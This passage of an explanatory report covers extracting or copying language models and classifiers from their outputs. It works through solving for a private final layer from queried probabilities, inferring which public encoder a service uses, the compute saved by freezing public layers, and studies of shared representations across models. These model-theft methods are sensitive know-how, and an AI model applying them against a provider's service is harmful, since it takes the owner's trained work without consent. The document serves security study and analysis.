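The lag probably depends partly on copying, however. Some open models have already learned from closed models' answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did through the web pages in its training data, and the lag might be longer if none had. Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP, about a ninth to a twelfth of its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative. Better training methods, more efficient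 designs and learning from other models' answers could each have contributed to this difference, but the compute totals do not show how much each did.

### Whether training one's own is still as cheap

In their 2024 blog post, Carlini and colleagues recalled the prevailing view that stealing or distilling a model "wouldn't be more cost effective than just training your own". Their attack on the final layer produced no working copy, so it did not test this view.

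The view is still plausible for a student that starts from random weights and has to match its teacher on every task. Such a student needs so many tokens that the extractor loses much of the saving, and ordinary training eventually works just as well. None of the experiments above compares the two methods at the scale of a leading commercial model, so this remains a judgement from smaller studies.

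DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student model suggests that the old view no longer holds for adding a particular skill to a good public base model. The saving depends on seeing the teacher's reasoning, which a provider can withhold. The table shows the two cases separately.

| Cost of building the original | Student from a public base | Student from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Skipped | Still paid, with some saving before the crossover |
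| Trial models and failed pre-training runs | Skipped | Mostly still paid |
| Collecting and cleaning pre-training text | Skipped | Partly skipped if the teacher writes or rewrites text |
| Example answers and human preferences | Mostly skipped | Mostly skipped |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Partly or wholly skipped if the answers show the reasoning | The same, once the student has enough general ability |
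| Choosing questions for the desired skills | Partly skipped if the teacher helps to write them | Partly skipped, but the questions must cover far more |
| Broad knowledge missing from the base | Still paid, through a better base or much more training | Still paid, as part of pre-training |
| Testing the finished model | Still paid | Still paid |
| Running the finished model | Still paid, less for a smaller student | Still paid, less for a smaller student |
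| Buying and checking the teacher's answers | Extra cost | Extra cost, for many more tokens |

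## What public, frozen early layers save

An extractor who starts from a public base model avoids paying for pre-training, whether or not the closed model was built on the same base. If the closed model's developer left the base's early layers frozen, the extractor can also run those same layers locally, which could reduce both the number of queries and the computation needed to train a copy. The saving in queries can be very large, but only under narrow conditions, while the saving in computation is much smaller but easier to get.

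### Solving for the private part

*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) studied text classifiers with a public encoder and a private final layer. The encoder turns a text into a hidden vector, and the final layer turns that vector into a score for each class. Because the encoder is public, the extractor can compute the hidden vector for any text. This removes an uncertainty in the attack on OpenAI's models, where the extractor saw logits but not hidden vectors and so could recover the final layer only up to an unknown matrix G.

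Take an encoder whose hidden vectors have two entries, h₁ and h₂, and a service that labels reviews as positive or negative. If p is the probability of "positive", then

log(p/(1 − p)) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + β

and the extractor has to find w₁, w₂ and β. Three reviews are enough.

| Review | Hidden vector (from the public encoder) | p (from the service) | log(p/(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 |
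| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 0.881 | 2 |

The rows give w₁ + β = 1, w₂ + β = −2 and 2w₁ + w₂ + β = 2, so w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and β = −1. For a fourth review with the hidden vector (3, 2), the extractor can calculate that the service would return 0.953, without querying it.

Tramèr and colleagues used the same calculation on logistic regression, with the raw input in place of the encoder's output. The real final layer has a separate set of weights for each class, and w₁ and w₂ are the differences between the two sets. Softmax depends only on these differences, so they reproduce every probability. Each answer supplies another equation for every additional class, so a hidden vector with H entries takes H + 1 queries in theory, regardless of the number of classes. In practice, rounding errors can make the solution inaccurate, and the extractor may need to collect extra answers and find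 the weights that fit them best.

The researchers tested this on SST2 and MNLI, the sentiment and sentence-comparison tasks from the earlier BERT experiments. BERT-base has a hidden dimension of 768, and BERT-small has a hidden dimension of 512.

| Task | Encoder | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's agreement with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | BERT-base, frozen | 769 | 75% | 100% |
| SST2 | BERT-base, fine-tuned | 1,821 | 91% | 83% |
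| SST2 | BERT-small, frozen | 513 | 70% | 100% |
| SST2 | BERT-small, fine-tuned | 1,821 | 87% | 79% |
| MNLI | BERT-base, frozen | 1,536 | 43% | 100% |
| MNLI | BERT-base, fine-tuned | 3,456 | 83% | 44% |
| MNLI | BERT-small, frozen | 1,024 | 45% | 100% |
| MNLI | BERT-small, fine-tuned | 3,584 | 77% | 44% |

The paper lists the query counts for the two frozen MNLI models the other way round, with 1,024 for BERT-base. But it also describes both counts as twice the hidden dimension, and twice BERT-base's hidden dimension is 1,536, so the listed numbers are probably swapped.

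With a frozen encoder, the copies match their targets perfectly, but the targets perform poorly. Freezing BERT-base lowered the sentiment classifier's accuracy by 16 percentage points. On MNLI, the frozen target scored 43%, while guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. An owner who cared about accuracy would have fine-tuned these encoders.

The method also needs a probability for every class. A service that returns only the top label gives the extractor an inequality instead of an equation. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues expect that rounding the probabilities or adding noise could also weaken the attack, though they did not test this.

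A more serious limit for language models is that the private part has to be a single linear layer. If a company froze the first half of a transformer and trained the second half, the extractor would know the vectors entering the private half. But the private half would still contain the attention steps and nonlinear functions that have kept weight recovery from going past the last layer.

### When the owner has fine-tuned the encoder

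Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, so the public version gives only approximate hidden vectors. To see how quickly this weakens the attack, the researchers varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Agreement fell as the rate rose, from 100% at a rate of zero to the 83% and 44% in the table at the highest rate tested. The 44% is not far above chance for a task with three answers.

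The algebra seems to save fewer queries than their comparison with Krishna and colleagues implies. They used 1,821 queries for SST2, 97% fewer than the 67,349 that Krishna and colleagues used to reach an agreement about ten points higher. But in their own later experiments, an ordinary student reached 92% agreement after training on a fine-tuned BERT-base classifier's answers to only 1,536 Wikipedia sentences. That student also started from public BERT, but it was free to change BERT's weights. The 1,821-query and 1,536-query experiments used different questions and probably different targets, so comparing them is rough. Once the owner had fine-tuned the encoder, though, ordinary training seems to have produced a better copy than the algebra with about the same number of queries.

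Neither method worked on MNLI with so few queries. The student trained on 1,536 answers agreed with its target only 38% of the time, and reaching 75% agreement took 39,270 answers.

The choice of queries also mattered. With 1,536 queries to the fine-tuned BERT-base sentiment classifier, a copy made with real sentences agreed with the target on 81% of other real sentences, while a copy made with random strings of words agreed on 63%. A detector for nonsense queries, like the one Krishna and colleagues built, would not flag an extractor who sends ordinary sentences.

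Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also combined the two methods. In their hybrid attack, the extractor first trains a student on the target's answers in the usual way, then discards the student's final layer and solves for a new one using the student's hidden vectors and the same answers. This takes no further queries and very little computation. When the number of queries was a tenth of the size of the target's training set, the new layer raised agreement by an average of 0.7 percentage points across 18 combinations of model and task. The largest gain was 4 points, for the small model DistilBERT on MNLI. With only twice as many queries as the hidden dimension, the hybrid copy was worse than the ordinary student in 12 of the 18 cases, once by nearly 10 points. The researchers think the student's encoder was still too unlike the target's for the new layer to help.

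### Finding out which public model a service uses

All of this assumes the extractor knows which encoder the service uses. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, tested whether an outsider could find out. They built 18 image-classification services from six public encoders and three sets of pictures. For each candidate encoder, they created noise-like images that only this encoder maps to almost the same vector as an ordinary photograph. If a service gives the noise and the photograph the same label unusually often, it probably uses that encoder.

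The test identified 16 of the 18 encoders and gave no answer for the other two. When the researchers removed the right encoder from the candidates, the test named a wrong one in one of six cases. Creating the images took a million queries to each candidate encoder, or about $100 at commercial prices.

They then copied three services built on one of these encoders, a ResNet-50, by training student networks on each service's answers to 50,000 unrelated pictures. Two of the students were small networks trained on top of a frozen encoder. The third was a whole image network trained from random weights. The table shows how often each student agreed with its target.

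| Pictures | Right encoder | Another public encoder | No public encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object and animal) | 98% | 74% | 19% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 62% | 8% | 14% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 76% | 24% | 2% |

Using the same encoder as the service can matter a great deal when the service has frozen it. In the BERT experiments, a stronger base could be better than the matching one, but all layers of both the target and the copy had been fine-tuned. The private portions of Fu's target models also contained nonlinear layers, so the extractor could not simply solve for them. Even with the right encoder and 50,000 answers, a large gap remained on house numbers.

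*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether two language models share an ancestor. It finds multiple-choice questions that the source model confidently gets wrong and that an unrelated model usually answers differently, then puts 40 of them to the suspect model. An instruction-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its base model on 39 of the 40, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched on only 10. Across 770 pairs of public models, the test identified 87.8% of the related pairs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best of four earlier methods identified 19%, partly because the models received their questions in different formats. When all the models received the same format, *Stemma*'s test identified 90% and the best earlier method 82%.

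This is a useful clue for an extractor, but it does not show that any layers stayed frozen, because Zhang and colleagues also count fully fine-tuned, merged and distilled models as relatives. Their models have at most 14 billion weights. An extractor who checked 100 unrelated bases would expect about one false match. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) points out that inspecting the weights is generally more reliable than judging from outputs, but an outsider can't inspect a closed model's weights.

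Once the extractor knows the base, a limited adaptation may take few queries to copy. In *Last One Standing*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2023) adapted GPT-2, GPT2-XL and LLaMA 7B to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, using three methods that leave the base's weights unchanged. One was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small correction to each weight table. The other two put either trained vectors or worked examples before the text. For all three base models, a student trained on only the labels from about 1,000 queries agreed with its target over 80% of the time.

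Every student used the same base model as its target, so the experiment can't measure how much sharing a base helped. The owner had needed only four examples in the prompt, 300 for LoRA or 800 for the trained vectors. The extractor used more examples than the owner and saved mainly on labelling them.

### What freezing saves in computation

If the private part is too complicated to solve for, the extractor has to train a replacement. Freezing the public layers reduces the compute needed per training token. Training usually takes 6N FLOP per token. The forward pass uses 2N, and the backward pass uses 2N to calculate the changes to the weights and 2N to pass the error back through the layers.

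Suppose that the first fraction f of the weights is frozen. The forward pass still runs through the whole model. The frozen layers need no changes to their weights, and the error can stop when it reaches them, because nothing nearer the input will use it. The backward pass therefore covers only the remaining weights, and the cost per token is

2N + 4(1 − f)N = (6 − 4f)N

Freezing half of the weights reduces the compute to 4N, which saves a third. Freezing 90% saves 60%. The saving stays below two thirds because the forward pass always takes 2N.

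Freezing early layers saves more compute than freezing late ones. If the last fraction f were frozen instead, the error would still have to pass back through those layers to reach the ones in training. Training would then take (6 − 2f)N compute, so freezing half the layers would save only a sixth.

LoRA shows the same effect. It freezes all of the base's weights but places its small corrections throughout the network, so training still has to propagate the error back through every layer. That leaves about 4N of the usual 6N operations per token. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, which reports research by Thinking Machines Lab, gives nearly the same figure, about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning. LoRA therefore takes about as much computation per token as training the later half of the model and freezing the rest. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* argues that small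 corrections suit fine-tuning because the data usually contains far less information than the base's weights can hold.

Freezing saves more compute when the student goes through the same answers several times. Frozen layers always produce the same vectors for the same text, so the extractor can run them once, store the vectors, and train the later layers on those. The compute per token is 6(1 − f)N for each pass through the stored vectors, plus 2fN for the single run of the frozen layers. The table gives the total compute per token with half of the weights frozen.

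| Passes through the answers | Nothing frozen | Half frozen | Half frozen, output stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6N | 4N | 4N |
| 3 | 18N | 12N | 10N |
| 10 | 60N | 40N | 31N |

Storing the early layers' output saves no computation if training makes only one pass over the data. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, those layers output 16,384 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, storing the output for 10 billion tokens would take about 330 terabytes.

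In the earlier example of a student with 405 billion weights, training on 10 billion tokens cost about $34,000 and the teacher's answers cost $100,000. Freezing half of the student would save about $11,000, or 8% of the total. Using 8% fewer answers would save just as much, because both costs rise in proportion to the number of tokens.

Starting from a public base reduces the number of training tokens far more than freezing layers could reduce the computation per token. Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 1,600 times as many tokens as the 10 billion in this example. Freezing can cut the extractor's own computation by at most a factor of three in a single pass over the data. An extractor who fine-tunes every layer of the base gives up only the saving from freezing.

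Freezing would matter more if the extractor had good early layers but had to train the later half from random weights. Generating T tokens of answers and training on them would take 2NT + 4NT = 6NT operations, compared with 8NT if the whole student started from random weights. Copying would then take as much computation as the original training when T reached the original token count, rather than three quarters of it.

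Such a student might also need fewer tokens, which could matter more than the lower cost per token. If the number of tokens fell in proportion to the weights left to train, the student would need half as many, each at two thirds of the cost, and training would cost a third as much as training the whole model. But the rule of about 20 tokens per weight comes from models trained as a whole, and none of the experiments here tests it on a half-frozen model.

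### When the copy does better without frozen layers

The arithmetic assumes that a student with frozen layers learns as well as one without them. *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a counterexample from image recognition. In its design, customers run a public image network on their own computers, encrypt the output and send it to a private final layer. An extractor who poses as a customer therefore knows every part of the model except that layer.

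The public part collects features from every level of the network and compresses them with a fixed random projection to 104,000 numbers per picture. The target recognises 101 kinds of object with 95.5% accuracy, so a product with a frozen encoder can work well, although the one built on BERT did not. The researchers trained three copies, all starting from the same public network, on the target's answers to 6,400 pictures.

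| Frozen in the copy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.7% |
| The image network | 83.4% |
| The image network and the projection | 55.8% |

The last copy had the same public part as the target and could differ only in its final layer, yet it was by far the worst. Wei and colleagues explain that the first copy did better because it could adjust all its weights to fit the answers.

Another reason may be that 6,400 queries give too few equations to determine the final layer's weights. The layer has 104,000 inputs, so an extractor would need up to 104,001 queries, and 6,400 is about 6% of that. Many different final layers fit so few answers, and most of them will give wrong answers on new pictures. For BERT-base, whose final layer has 768 inputs, 769 queries were enough.

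This may also explain why the right encoder helped so much in Fu and colleagues' experiments. They used 50,000 queries, and a ResNet-50 normally passes on only 2,048 numbers per picture, so their extractor had many more answers than inputs to the private part. The extractor in a separate test by Wei and colleagues had far fewer answers, from at most 5,000 queries, and copies using the target's own public part were not consistently better than copies built on a different network.

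The number of features can't be the whole explanation, however. When the researchers took a similar number of features from the image network's final layer alone, copies of the resulting service scored 19 to 27 percentage points higher. The final layer has discarded most details that don't help to recognise objects, so the private part has less to do and is easier to imitate. A service that puts a small private layer on top of a public model's final output has the same weakness.

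In one test, knowing part of a private network raised the copy's accuracy by 43 to 44 points at 5,000 queries. That gain came from weights the owner had trained for the private task, which public weights contain nothing about.

All three copies in the table started from public weights, so the experiment compares freezing those weights with fine-tuning them and doesn't measure how much starting from them helps. It also covers only classifiers, and the researchers leave transformers and models that generate text to future work.

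Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) reused known layers in a language model in *Clone What You Can't Steal*, but they obtained those layers through an attack. They recovered the target's output table from its logits, up to the usual unknown matrix, then froze this table in the copy and trained the layers between input and output on the target's answers. GPT-2 models use the same table to read tokens in and to score them at the end. In the copy closest to the target's size, the frozen table makes up nearly half of the weights.

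They report that this copy's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was only 7.3% higher than the target's. But they never trained the same copy without the recovered table, so the result doesn't show that the table helped. The target was distilGPT-2, a public model with 81 million weights, about one five-thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The attack also needed at least 769 logits per query, while OpenAI's API had returned log-probabilities for five tokens.

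The comparison is also doubtful because the target itself had a perplexity of 1,826, equivalent on average to guessing among 1,826 equally likely tokens. That is extremely poor for a working language model and suggests a problem with the set-up or the measurement. Coming within 7% of such a score is weak evidence of a good copy, with or without the recovered table.

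## Whether separately trained language models share early layers

Freezing public layers helps an extractor only if the closed model contains those layers. If a developer pre-trained its model from random weights, nobody outside the company has its early layers. But all language models perform similar tasks on a text before predicting the next token, and researchers have found many resemblances between models from different companies. Whether a resemblance helps an extractor depends on what the two models have in common.

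A closed model and a public model may share weights if both started as copies of the same base model and later training left some of those weights unchanged. The extractor can then run the shared layers from the public model to get exactly the vectors that the closed model computes in those layers.

Two separately trained models may have similar representations even if their weights are completely different. This means that a simple rule converts the hidden vectors of one model into those of the other. The rule is usually a linear map, which multiplies each vector by a fixed matrix M.

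The equation-solving attack on a private final layer would work if the private and public encoders had an exact linear match. In the earlier example, the service computed 2h₁ − h₂ − 1 from a public hidden vector (h₁, h₂). Suppose it instead applies that formula to the output of a private encoder, which is always (h₁ + h₂, h₂). Its score is then 2(h₁ + h₂) − h₂ − 1 = 2h₁ + h₂ − 1. An extractor who solves the equations with the public vectors gets the weights 2 and 1 and the constant −1, and can predict every answer without knowing how the two encoders are related. But separately trained models match only approximately, and the attack became unreliable even when an owner had fine-tuned a shared encoder, so in practice it needs shared weights.

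Finally, parts of the two models may have similar functions. For example, the early layers of both might combine the tokens "un", "believ" and "able" into a single word. From this, an extractor would know what the layers do, but not their weights or vectors.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar but finer distinction. It treats as separate questions whether two networks give the same outputs, reach them by the same steps, hold the same information in their vectors, and have individual components that do the same specialised job.

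### Matching neurons one by one

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image networks of the same design on the same pictures, changing only the random starting weights. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. For each neuron in one network, the researchers looked for the neuron in the same layer of another network whose responses to a large set of pictures correlated best with its own. A correlation of 1 means two neurons' responses rise and fall together exactly.

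| Layer | Neurons with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

The earliest layers were the most alike, but even in the first, one neuron in six had no close counterpart. Some of these unmatched neurons corresponded to a combination of several neurons in the other network. Li and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons. In the first layer, a sum of 4.7 of the 96 neurons, on average, predicted the response fairly well. From the third layer on, the predictions were poor, and they could not tell whether the networks differed or the method had failed.

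They concluded that networks learn many of the same small groups of features but divide each group among neurons differently. One network might represent human faces with six neurons and another with five. Both would hold the same information about faces, but reordering their neurons would not make their weight tables equal.

Very few neurons match between separately trained language models. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds on the same data. They recorded every neuron's activity over 100 million tokens and found the neuron in each of the other models that correlated with it most. To account for chance correlations, they also measured the best match after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other model. They called a neuron universal if its correlation with its real matches exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5 on average.

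Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium, or 1.3%, counted as universal. The figure was about the same for Pythia-160M, a small research model, and 4.2% for GPT-2 Small. The researchers acknowledge that there is no natural cut-off for universality, so a different threshold would give different percentages. The universal neurons usually have functions that people can describe. For instance, one is active when the previous token contains a comma, and another when the text is medical.

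Gurnee and colleagues used models with the same architecture and data to give universal neurons the best chance of appearing, so models from different companies probably share even fewer. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five such models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% were still universal at later checkpoints. Disabling those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the output. Separately trained models may therefore share some of the most important neurons near the input, but an extractor would also need the rest of the layer.

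### Comparing whole layers

Two layers can hold the same information but spread it over their neurons differently, and matching single neurons misses this. Measures of representational similarity compare whole layers. SVCCA, which Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017, first finds the directions in which each layer's vectors vary most, then looks for combinations of these directions that correlate strongly between the two layers. CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, checks whether pairs of inputs with similar vectors in one layer also have similar vectors in the other.

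A third measure, mutual nearest neighbours, is simple enough to work out by hand for four texts and two models whose hidden vectors have two entries. Each vector then points in some direction on a flat page. In each model, a text's nearest neighbour is the other text whose vector points in the closest direction.

| Text | Direction in model A | Nearest text in A | Direction in model B | Nearest text in B |
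|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe | 10° | Cake recipe | 100° | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | 20° | Soup recipe | 120° | Soup recipe |
| Football report | 70° | Election report | 150° | Cake recipe |
| Election report | 85° | Football report | 190° | Football report |

Three of the four texts have the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the models' similarity is 75%, even though none of the directions is the same. The measure depends only on which texts end up close together, so it can also compare models with vectors of different lengths.

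In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) applied this measure to 24 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. They gave each model 2,048 texts from the web and found each text's ten nearest neighbours at every layer. For one text about a series on climbing training, layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours. Two random sets of ten would share 0.05 texts on average. Layer 30 of the same Llama model had ten completely different neighbours, six of which were also among the ten at layer 40 of Gemma.

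In every pair of models in the collection, layers at about the same relative depth were more alike on average than other pairs of layers, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 0.5% of the time. For example, a layer 30% of the way through one model tends to match a layer about 30% of the way through another.

Wolfram and Schein found about as much similarity between models in the middle and late layers as in the early ones, although an older study of BERT-era models had found early layers more alike. However, in a comparison of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B with the 32-layer Mistral-7B, the early layers corresponded almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to a few in the smaller one. The researchers suggest that models of any size have to parse their input, whereas the more abstract processing in the middle layers can be compressed. They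 cite other studies in which early layers handle parsing and basic grammar, and later ones determine the next token.

### How similarity scores can mislead

A few extreme values can produce a high score. Suppose that one neuron in each of two models responds to five texts as follows:

| Text | Neuron in model A | Neuron in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
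| 5 | 20 | 20 |

The correlation is exactly zero on the first four texts, but adding the fifth raises it to 0.996. For single neurons, SVCCA equals the absolute value of the correlation and linear CKA equals its square, so both would indicate a nearly perfect match.

The nearest-neighbour measure is less sensitive to extreme values, but a superficial feature can still dominate it. Many of the texts that Llama and Gemma both placed near the climbing text ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Wolfram and Schein respond that two separately trained models still had to respond to the same superficial feature at the same depth. That is a good argument that the models are alike, but an extractor needs them to share far more than sensitivity to one such feature.

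A comparison that allows any linear map can also make unrelated models appear to match. If the vectors have more entries than there are test inputs, some linear map will turn almost any set of vectors into any other. Llama-3.1-8B has a hidden dimension of 4,096, so with 2,048 texts a linear map could fit its vectors perfectly to those of an unrelated model. Kornblith and colleagues raised this objection to SVCCA and related measures when they proposed CKA.

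Scores also depend on the texts used. When Wolfram and Schein gave one model English book passages and another model the German translations, the matching pattern became weak. They claim only that models share nearest-neighbour relationships, not that these are the correct measure of similarity. The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Gurnee and colleagues list one study that found "very low similarity" between networks with different starting weights, and a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, who could join different networks together with little loss.

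### Joining two models

Bansal and colleagues use model stitching to test how similar two models are. The first part of one model processes the text, a linear map converts the resulting vectors, and the last part of the other model makes the prediction. The joined model can predict well only if the converted vectors contain the information that the later layers need.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined small and large language models from the same family, near the middle for Pythia and GPT-2 and about three quarters of the way through for Gemma. The table shows the loss in predicting the next token, so lower is better. Giving equal probability to each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would produce a loss of 10.8.

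| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small first, then large | Large first, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million and 160 million weights | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2, 2 billion and 9 billion weights | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The joined models work, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that models trained on the same data share features. They note that the weaker model limits the result. All six combinations predict text worse than the small model does on its own, though GPT-2 Small followed by GPT-2 Medium is worse by only 0.01. Someone who had the early layers of a small public model and the later layers of a large closed one would have done at least as well in these tests by running the small model.

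An extractor could not build such a model anyway, because an API customer has no way to fit the map. Chen and colleagues ran the same text through both models and adjusted the map until the converted vectors were as close as possible to the second model's own, but an API customer never sees the closed model's hidden vectors. Fitting the map from outputs instead would require passing the converted vectors through the closed model's later layers, which the customer doesn't have either.

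The same study did measure a saving in computation, but in training a sparse autoencoder, a research tool that breaks a model's hidden vectors into features that people can interpret. Chen and colleagues trained one on the smaller Pythia model, converted it with their map and used it as the starting point for the larger model's autoencoder. Training the second autoencoder to a high standard then took 30% to 50% less computation, even counting the computation used to fit the map. The result shows that similar representations can save computation for someone who has both models' weights.

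### Common directions in the weights

The claims so far concern what models compute, while *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) concerns their weights. Kaushik and colleagues analysed over 1,200 networks and argue that the weights of networks with the same architecture converge to a small set of common directions, largely regardless of starting weights or training data.

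The method takes the same weight table from many models, subtracts an average, and finds the directions in which the columns vary most. Each model's column is then approximately the average plus a weighted sum of these shared directions. If a table has 768 rows and 16 directions are enough, each column needs 16 coefficients instead of 768 numbers.

The researchers applied this to about 500 vision transformers, downloaded without selection. They then rebuilt five others that had not been used to find the directions, and average accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%. They also trained a vision model for new tasks by adjusting only 10,000 coefficients instead of all 86 million weights. It scored 90.1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, compared with 92.8% when all the weights were adjusted. The gap was larger on pictures of flowers, where it scored 90.1% compared with 98.8%.

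An extractor that knew such directions for a closed language model would have thousands of times fewer numbers to find. However, the language-model evidence comes largely from models built from the same base. The 500 Mistral-7B models in the study are all LoRA corrections to a single base. The paper's introduction describes the 50 LLaMA3-8B models as having different initialisations, but the results section calls them fine-tuned, so they presumably all started from Meta's published weights. Shared directions among corrections to one base are not very surprising, and they are weak evidence about models that two companies each pre-train separately.

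The tests with networks trained from scratch are smaller and cover only images and 3D shapes. In the clearest one, Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt image classifiers from directions found in nine separately trained networks, and accuracy on tasks left out of the calculation fell from 81.0% to 77.9%. This is some evidence that networks can share structure without starting from the same pretrained model. However, they compare only models with the same architecture, and they say their theory motivates the method but does not prove that such directions are universal.

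An extractor would also need public models to calculate the directions from. If the closed model was fine-tuned from a public base, other fine-tuned versions of that base might work. The extractor would then already have the base, so knowing the directions would mainly make adjusting it cheaper. In a language test with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, training only the coefficients was about twice as fast as LoRA and just as accurate.

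### Starting from a larger model's first layers

*Pre-training Small Base LMs with Fewer Tokens* (Sanyal, Sanghavi and Dimakis, 2024) tests how useful another model's early layers are to someone who has its weights. Its method, Inheritune, copies the first few layers of a trained model, together with its token table and output layer, and trains all the layers of the resulting smaller model further on ordinary text.

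Their large model was OpenLLaMA-3B, which has 26 layers and was trained on a trillion tokens. They kept the first 13 layers, leaving a model with 1.5 billion weights, and trained it for eight passes over a billion tokens, which took less than 12 hours on one graphics card. By the 6ND rule, this extra training used about 0.4% as much computation as the original training.

Sanyal and colleagues report that the small model kept 89% of the original's average accuracy on nine tests, and 94% of its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Those percentages look less impressive when compared with the scores from guessing. The table also includes Pythia-1.4B, a model of similar size trained from random weights on 300 billion tokens. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell which of two people or things a sentence refers to. The guessing score for BoolQ is the score for always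 giving the more common answer.

| Test | Guessing | OpenLLaMA-3B | First 13 layers, trained further | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 75.0% | 56.5% | 70.9% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 57.0% |
| BoolQ | 62% | 67.2% | 61.7% | 63.1% |
| MNLI | 33% | 37.3% | 34.4% | 32.8% |
| MMLU | 25% | 27.2% | 25.7% | 25.6% |

On most of these tests, the small model does little better than guessing. Even the original is barely above chance on MMLU, so keeping 94% of its score means very little. PIQA separates the models best, and on it the small model lost about three quarters of the original's advantage over guessing. Training on 50 billion tokens instead of one billion, and starting from models with 7 billion weights, raised the MMLU score to at most 26.7%.

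The team's experiments with GPT-2 are stronger evidence because they measured loss, which shows small improvements that multiple-choice scores miss. The researchers trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on about 9 billion tokens of web text, then used their first layers to initialize smaller models. The smaller models took about half as many steps to reach the same loss as randomly initialized models of the same size. In two of the three sizes, they went on to reach a lower loss than the randomly initialized models did in twice as many steps.

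Halving the steps halves the computation if the larger model already exists and the first attempt succeeds. Sanyal and colleagues needed three attempts for GPT-2 Medium, with 12, 14 and 16 layers. If each ran for the full 100,000 steps, the three together took more computation than training a 16-layer model from random weights for 200,000 steps. They describe the repeated rounds as expensive.

A 16-layer model that started from GPT-2 Medium's first layers also learned faster and reached a lower final loss than one that started from random weights and trained on GPT-2 Medium's full output probabilities. Someone copying a closed model usually has neither its layers nor its full output probabilities.

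The researchers initialized four-layer models with layers from different parts of a 12-layer GPT-2 Small. The layers nearest the input were not the best ones to start from.

| Starting weights | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Random | 3.25 |
| Layers 1 to 4 | 3.22 |
| Layers 5 to 8 | 3.19 |
| Layers 9 to 12 | 3.23 |

The differences are small, but the middle layers helped most. Sanyal and colleagues explain that attention in many late layers of these models has degenerated, so that each token attends to almost the same thing, and that a layer is worth inheriting if its attention still differs between tokens. *PanGu-π Pro* (2024) also selects layers by importance instead of taking the first ones. It measured how a model with 7 billion weights performed with some layers skipped, and used the most useful parts as starting weights for a model with 1 billion weights. This also gave a lower loss than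 random starting weights.

Downloading a complete base model saves far more than inheriting part of one, so someone copying a closed model would use Inheritune only if no public base model were the right size.

### Closed models with and without a public ancestor

Two separately trained models do not share weights, even if their representations are similar. If they have different hidden dimensions, their weight tables have different shapes. GPT-2 Small passes on 768 numbers per token and GPT-2 Medium passes on 1,024, so Medium's later layers cannot take Small's vectors as input without a map. Models with different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, also have different numbers of vectors for the same sentence. Wolfram and Schein avoided this problem by comparing only the vector at the last token of each text. If two runs differ only in their random seeds, their tables have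 the same shape, but the rows and columns stand for different features.

Unlike separately trained models, some closed products start from open weights. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, announced in February 2025 that it had built its Sonar model on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and trained it further to make its answers more factual and readable. It sold access to Sonar through an API, while anyone could download the Llama model. An extractor trying to copy Sonar would therefore know which weights Sonar had started from. The early layers of the two models may still differ, since further training can change every layer.

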